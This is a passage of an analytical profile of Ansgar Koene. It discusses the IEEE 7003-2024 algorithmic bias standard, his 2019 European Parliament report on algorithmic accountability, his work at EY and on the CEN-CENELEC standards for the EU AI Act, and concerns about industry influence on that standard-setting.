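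It also has to keep measuring after launch. A system's performance can change as customers, products and data change, which engineers call drift. Suppose the retailer closes the gap and then admits thousands of outside sellers, many of whom post photographs without the text descriptions that screen readers need. The rate for screen-reader users could fall back to 60% while the overall rate slipped from 90% to 89.4%, a change too small to notice on a chart.

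The standard also includes guidance on defining the limits within which an organisation has tested its system. If the retailer wants to use its recommender for a new age group or type of product, it should test again and update the profile. The standard also covers people misreading a system's output. For instance, a buyer at the retailer might conclude that customers dislike a product because the system rarely recommends it, when the system has little data about it.

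### From "negative" to "productive" bias

The group's description of its aim changed over the years. In 2017 the project was to help developers address and eliminate "negative bias". Since the standard's publication, the group has described the goal on its IEEE page as "optimizing productive bias" and reducing harmful bias. According to The Fast Mode's article, people are wrong to assume that bias is always negative, since an app for prostate health, for example, ought to favour men.

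Much of this is the project's original position under a new name. From the start, the project accepted operationally justified bias as a fundamental part of sorting information and making decisions. For example, a recommender has to treat customers differently to be useful.

A more important change in wording is that the project's purpose in 2017 was to avoid "unjustified" differences in a system's impact on users, while the published purpose, as IEEE gives it, is to avoid "unwanted" differences in impact on stakeholders. If a bank charges borrowers in one district more, under the old wording it has to give a reason, which outsiders can then judge. Under the new wording, it is unclear whose wishes count, because the bank may want the difference and the borrowers will not. The published purpose partly compensates for this because it also includes measuring how a system uses bias and telling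 users and regulators about it.

The concept of bias has also broadened. The Fast Mode's article describes a self-driving car that has learnt only from German streets as biased against other countries. Testing the car elsewhere is wise, but if every failure in unfamiliar conditions is bias, the word no longer refers specifically to unfair treatment of people. The group had decided in November 2022 not to define bias in the project's scope, to avoid restricting how people could use the standard (IEEE, 2022).

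### Compliance without fairness

The weakness of a standard made up of procedures is that an organization can follow it without fixing the bias it finds. The retailer could identify its screen-reader users, test the system properly, record the 30-point gap in its bias profile, decide that a remedy costs too much, and launch without improving the poor service those users get.

Koene and colleagues anticipated some of this. They planned background sections on the law, psychology and cultural context of bias so that designers would go beyond "tick-box" compliance and engage with the ethical issues. Such sections are unusual in an industry standard. They also planned questions to make designers examine their own choices, much as managers have to question everyday habits to find unconscious prejudice. They expected a documented method to make systems easier for regulators and other outsiders to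 audit.

The hope for the background sections seems optimistic, since a designer can read about the psychology of bias and change nothing. The argument about auditing is better, because a regulator who suspects discrimination could see the 60% figure in the bias profile and ask why the company accepted it, whereas without a profile the regulator may have to run tests that the company never ran. But the regulator needs the right to see the profile, and a voluntary standard cannot create that right. A company might even decide not to measure a gap in case a customer's lawyer later finds the record.

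Fixed limits on outcomes would solve this problem, but no single limit would suit every system. A 10-point gap between groups might hardly matter in a system that recommends novels, but it could be dangerous in one that reads patients' faces to help decide who needs treatment first, another of the cases that the group collected in 2018. IEEE therefore had a good reason to standardise the procedure and leave the limits to legislators and regulators in each field. However, an organisation that follows the standard can show at most that it looked for bias and what it did about the results, which does not prove that its system is fair. Koene had promised more in a statement that Horizon reprinted when the standard came out, saying that it would provide the accountability needed to show that algorithms are free of negative bias against protected groups.

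An independent certifier could check whether the organisation did enough. In 2017 Koene expected certification to take place under the standard itself. IEEE instead set up a separate scheme, the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), and Koene led its group on bias. The scheme was under way by the time of IEEE's *P7003 Draft Agenda* (2019), and IEEE (2020) lists preparations for its second phase. The relationship between the two projects was still unsettled in April 2022, when a presentation by Ali Hessami on ECPAIS was scheduled, followed by a discussion of how it and P7003 should interact (IEEE 2022). In November members considered removing the word "certification" from the project's description, on the grounds that certifying is not the goal of a standard. The published purpose still mentions "certification-oriented" processes but no longer includes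 a promise of certification under the standard.

There is little public evidence that organisations adopted IEEE 7003-2024 in 2025 or 2026. Two weeks after the standard appeared, the law firm DLA Piper published a guide suggesting that parts of the standard might help companies comply with the EU's AI Act and Colorado's AI law. The guide shows early interest among lawyers, whose business includes explaining new rules to clients, but not use by developers. The standard is also not an official route to compliance in Europe, where a separate committee writes the standards that support the Act. Some companies may be using IEEE 7003-2024 already, since they can download and follow it without telling anyone.

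## Advice to parliaments and the role at EY

Koene's most detailed proposals for regulating algorithmic systems are in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019). He was the main author, with eight co-authors from Oxford, Purdue University, the AI Now Institute and EMLS RI. They wrote it for the European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). It was background reading for members of the Parliament, and the opinions in it are the authors' own.

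### Transparency as a tool

Koene and his co-authors treated transparency as a tool, mainly for holding organisations to account. They listed seven things an organisation could disclose about a system: its data, algorithms, goals and outcomes, its compliance with the rules, any outside influence on its results, and its use of personal data. Different people need different information. Someone deciding whether to get into a self-driving car may want to know how its maker ranks safety against journey time, while an accident investigator needs to know how worn the brakes were.

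Publishing source code rarely answers such questions. Suppose a council uses software to choose which benefit claims to check for fraud. The code might be a few hundred lines for finding patterns in 200,000 old cases. The patterns themselves, which determine whom the council investigates, are not in the code. If the council also published the finished model, outsiders might be able to recover people's personal data from it.

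The authors therefore distinguished between how a system works and how it behaves. An auditor could give the council's software pairs of claims that are identical except for the postcode, or compare how often it picks out people from different groups. Neither test requires following the model's calculations, but the auditor usually needs help from whoever built or runs the system.

The authors did not expect market pressure to produce that cooperation. Customers can't favour the fairer of two systems if they understand neither, and even judges and lawyers struggle to evaluate algorithmic decisions. Companies seemed to act mostly in response to bad publicity. The authors had more hope for industry standards, perhaps with a regulator supervising their use, but the standards were still being developed.

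### Four policy options and the AI Act

The STOA study ends with four sets of recommendations. To raise public awareness, it recommends teaching people the basics of how algorithms make decisions and providing short, standard notices about such decisions, similar to nutrition labels. It also recommends that governments give investigative journalists computing power and technical help, and protect people from prosecution if they breach copyright or terms of service in the public interest.

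One of their examples was ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It prompted research showing that a system generally cannot be unbiased by every measure at once. If a share $p$ of a group reoffends, the overall error rate for that group is

$$E = p \times FNR + (1-p) \times FPR$$

where $FNR$ is the share of reoffenders whom the system rates as safe, and $FPR$ is the share of everyone else whom it rates as dangerous. Suppose these rates are 30% and 10% in each of two groups. If half of the first group reoffends, its overall error rate is 20%. If a fifth of the second group reoffends, its rate is 14%. Unless the two kinds of error are equally common, a designer can equalise the overall rates only by making one of the other rates unequal. Anyone who certifies such a system as unbiased therefore has to say by which measure.

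The authors recommended that public authorities carry out algorithmic impact assessments, based partly on those used in environmental policy. Suppose a city wants software that selects families for visits by social workers. It would first publish its definition of an algorithmic system, so that residents know which purchases are covered, and announce the software's purpose. It would then assess the risk of errors, bias and harm, explain how it would reduce them, and publish a plan for giving outside researchers continuing access. Residents would comment before the city issued the final assessment, and could later challenge the assessment if it failed to deal with a problem they had raised. The city would repeat the assessment regularly, and its contracts would require vendors to supply the necessary information.

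The weakness of this plan is that the city assesses itself, probably when it already wants the software. Much depends on the right to challenge, which achieves little unless a court or another body can make the city respond.

The authors thought that requiring the same of most private companies would cost too much for the risk involved. They proposed a regulator that would grade systems by factors such as scale, effect on human rights and whether the consequences are reversible. Companies whose systems could do severe, irreversible harm would need an impact assessment, which they could submit in confidence to protect trade secrets. In highly sensitive fields such as private health care, the regulator could reject a system. For harm of medium severity, companies would accept strict liability, compensating people even if nobody proves negligence. They could reduce this liability by having the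 system certified.

Suppose a letting agency's software wrongly rejects 100 tenants a year, and each loses £500. If all of them claimed, strict liability would cost the agency £50,000 a year, giving it a good reason to fix the errors. But tenants may not know that the software made a mistake, for the same reasons that customers can't put pressure on the market. If only ten claim, the agency pays £5,000. The proposal partly addresses this, since the regulator would also advise citizens and investigate suspected violations. Certification brings another risk. If a certificate halves the agency's liability, a cheap one is worth buying even if it does nothing to reduce errors, so the scheme depends on how demanding the certifiers are.

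The last recommendations, which were international, were to create a permanent global forum on governing algorithms and for the EU to defend regulators' access to algorithms in trade talks. Japan and the United States had both proposed trade rules to protect source code.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also grades systems by risk. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the Act's main features in its report *Bias baked in* (2025). The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, an estimated 10–15% of all AI, in areas such as education, work and the courts. Companies that provide these systems must carry out a conformity assessment to check that they meet the law's requirements. For most systems, companies can do this themselves, which industry had lobbied for.

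This is weaker than what Koene and his co-authors proposed for the most sensitive systems, which would have needed a regulator's approval. The Act requires an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights for some high-risk systems, but not the public comment period they proposed. It also has fines but no strict liability scheme to compensate people. The similarities don't show that the study influenced the Act, because much of the earlier writing the authors reviewed already favoured regulating technology in proportion to risk.

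### Advice in the UK and the move to EY

In the UK, Koene also helped to write a report on bias in decisions made with algorithms for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, and gave evidence to twelve parliamentary inquiries, according to an undated EY biography. Horizon Digital Economy Research reported that he also contributed to a parliamentary briefing on interpretable machine learning. Committees usually invite written evidence from anyone, so the number of inquiries is weak evidence of his influence.

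Horizon Digital Economy Research announced that Koene had started as an assistant director at EY's AI Lab "at the beginning of June" and would stay at Horizon one day a week. The notice doesn't give the year, but it was most likely 2019. A third-party profile lists him at EY from June 2019, and in Pondering AI's *AI Principles in Practice with Ansgar Koene*, a podcast interview from about 2021, he said that he had been purely an academic until two years earlier. The profile gives him his present title from the start, which conflicts with Horizon's notice. He was Global AI Ethics and Regulatory Leader at EY by the time of the MyData conference in December 2020.

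His first job at EY was to advise its Trusted AI programme on regulation, work with policymakers on turning ethical principles into practice, and lead the development of teaching tools about AI. He now leads the firm's public policy work on AI, according to a conference biography from EY. In this role he helps companies understand the rules and discusses those rules with the officials who make them.

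It is unclear whether he still works at Nottingham. In July 2026 EY listed him as a part-time senior research fellow there, but Horizon Digital Economy Research had called him a former fellow when it announced the publication of IEEE 7003-2024. Horizon is the better authority on its own staff, though it may have meant only that his full-time post had ended.

EY also lists him as a trustee of the 5Rights Foundation, formerly iRights, which had been CaSMa's main partner. He has worked on an IEEE standard for age-appropriate digital services, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. He advises AfroLeadership, an NGO based in Cameroon, on AI and data ethics. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists him under his EY title as a business observer in its AI expert network. The third-party profile lists several more roles, including advising a UN body on AI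 and sitting on the ethics board of a company called Hayden AI, but these are less certain because the profile gets his title wrong.

### Standards for the AI Act

Koene's work on standards continued in Europe. The AI Act is vague on many points. For example, it requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be acceptable, but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The EU left such details to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that had set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Koene became joint leader (co-convenor) of its Working Group 2 on operational aspects. A biography from March 2025 describes his role as co-convening the work on conformity assessment, alongside his job at EY. EY's page of July 2026 does not mention JTC 21, so it is uncertain whether he still held the position then.

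The committee's technical report on conformity assessment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reviews ways of assessing products, services, management systems, organisations and people, and examines how the features of AI affect the usual methods. A safety inspector can test a kettle once and assume that identical kettles will behave the same way, but a company may retrain an AI system after it has been tested, so an assessor also has to consider how the company manages changes.

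A European standard gains legal effect when the European Commission reviews it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

EN 18286 was the first standard to appear, in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it helps companies set up the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, might need rules on who approves a change to the model and what records they keep. If the company follows the standard, authorities will presume that it complies with Article 17. That presumption does not cover whether its data are representative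 or its rankings accurate, which other articles and standards address.

Work on the standards ran late, and the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the preceding consultation had a positive result, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would deal with comments from the consultation in the next version. This saves time, but companies may rely on a standard with a flaw that someone has already pointed out.

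The EU also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), members voted for the delay by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, so that the necessary standards would be in place. The law firm Cooley reports that the change took effect on 27 July. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 and systems built into products until 2 August 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

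Companies could rely on the standard EN 18286 for legal purposes from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. Under the old timetable, the requirements would have taken effect ten weeks earlier. The delay gives companies that make stand-alone systems more than 13 months to put the standard into practice. But the new dates are fixed, so the requirements will apply even if other standards are late again.

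### Koene's views on accountability and risk

In the Pondering AI interview, Koene traced his interest in ethics to his work on robots. Roboticists wanted data on how children learn to walk, but psychologists published it in journals that roboticists didn't read. He became interested in sharing data between disciplines, then in using online data to model behaviour, and then in the ethics of using that data, which was the subject of his work on CaSMa.

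Koene argued that accountability belongs with whoever had the power to choose differently. If a company builds a harmful system, he would blame someone senior enough to have decided against building it, rather than the data scientist who wrote one line of code. If a company buys its AI from a supplier, he would hold the buyer largely responsible, because it knows how it will use the system. But he said suppliers must disclose the conditions in which they tested the system. A face recognition system trained on photographs from one country may fail in another, and a buyer who doesn't know where the photographs came from can't judge the risk.

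Koene praised the draft AI Act for concentrating on intended use, but he did not accept intended use as an excuse for ignoring how a service is actually used. He thought that if a service is officially for people aged 13 and over, but its owner knows that many users are younger, the owner should protect them. He favoured teaching people about algorithms but thought this had limits, since no one can expect a ten-year-old to think through the consequences of sharing data.

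He also identified a gap in risk-based regulation, which can miss effects that build up gradually. A regulator can examine a bank's decision to refuse someone a loan, but a recommender system may change what a person reads over thousands of suggestions, none of which does noticeable harm. Koene did not offer a solution, but he wanted regulators to look ahead because a widely used system can harm tens of thousands of people before anyone reacts. He contrasted this with road safety, where a traffic light often goes up only after an accident.

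He advised the public to be sceptical of any product that is supposed to do something no human could conceivably do, even with a great deal of data. For instance, he dismissed technology marketed as reading emotions from head vibrations. The rule is useful against false advertising but can be too strict. In 2018, Google researchers showed that software could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors had not known how to do.

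When asked what might cause the next major problem, Koene suggested something seemingly harmless, such as a home voice assistant. He said this before ChatGPT was released in 2022, and his views may have changed since.

EY published its position on more powerful AI in *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026), which recommends stronger governance, board oversight and independent assurance, meaning outside checks that give others grounds for confidence in a system. Koene is not among the authors, so the article is not evidence of his views on superintelligence.

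### Assurance firms as rule-makers

EY sells services related to the rules that JTC 21 helps to write. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023), for example, advertises help with making AI accountable. Corporate Europe Observatory objects to the influence of companies and consultancies on the committee. It found 143 people who said online that they were involved in JTC 21, of whom 54 represented companies, 24 consultancies, 23 universities and think tanks, and 13 civil society. EY and Deloitte each had several representatives. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent, and the Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay some of them to speak in countries where the companies have no office.

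The group's main figure, that 55% of members come from industry, includes consultants; companies alone make up 38%. The committee publishes no list of members, so the group relied largely on LinkedIn, where consultants probably advertise their work more than academics do. The true share could therefore be lower, though the European Commission (2025) accepts that industry has a majority. The Commission considers this useful because the standards are highly technical, and says that civil society has more experts on this committee than on those for other safety rules.

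There is a good case for including industry's experts, because someone who has never built an AI system might propose that training data contain no errors, without realising that nobody can check ten million records by hand. But that is not a reason to give them a majority.

EY's interests also differ from those of a company that develops AI. Developers usually gain from light rules, while an assurance firm may earn more from detailed rules that require outside checks. However, EY's clients may include developers, so it could have reasons to favour either. Koene's support for certification did not come from EY, because he and his co-authors had already recommended it in the STOA study, which they completed in March 2019, probably about three months before he joined the firm.

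In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, the group Koene co-convened, and for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. The Commission replied that its digital department did not receive the minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. The campaigners then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Among other things, they asked that consultants disclose their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September.

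In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials observe JTC 21 and that it reviews every standard before citing it, but that it has no power to interfere in the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Its officials can reject a standard that conflicts with the Act, but the public still can't tell whose interests influenced the choices that the Act leaves open, such as how much risk is acceptable. In 2019 Koene and his co-authors argued that the public may have an interest in knowing whether someone has deliberately skewed an algorithm's results. The same argument supports asking consultants on JTC 21, including EY's, to say which clients they represent.
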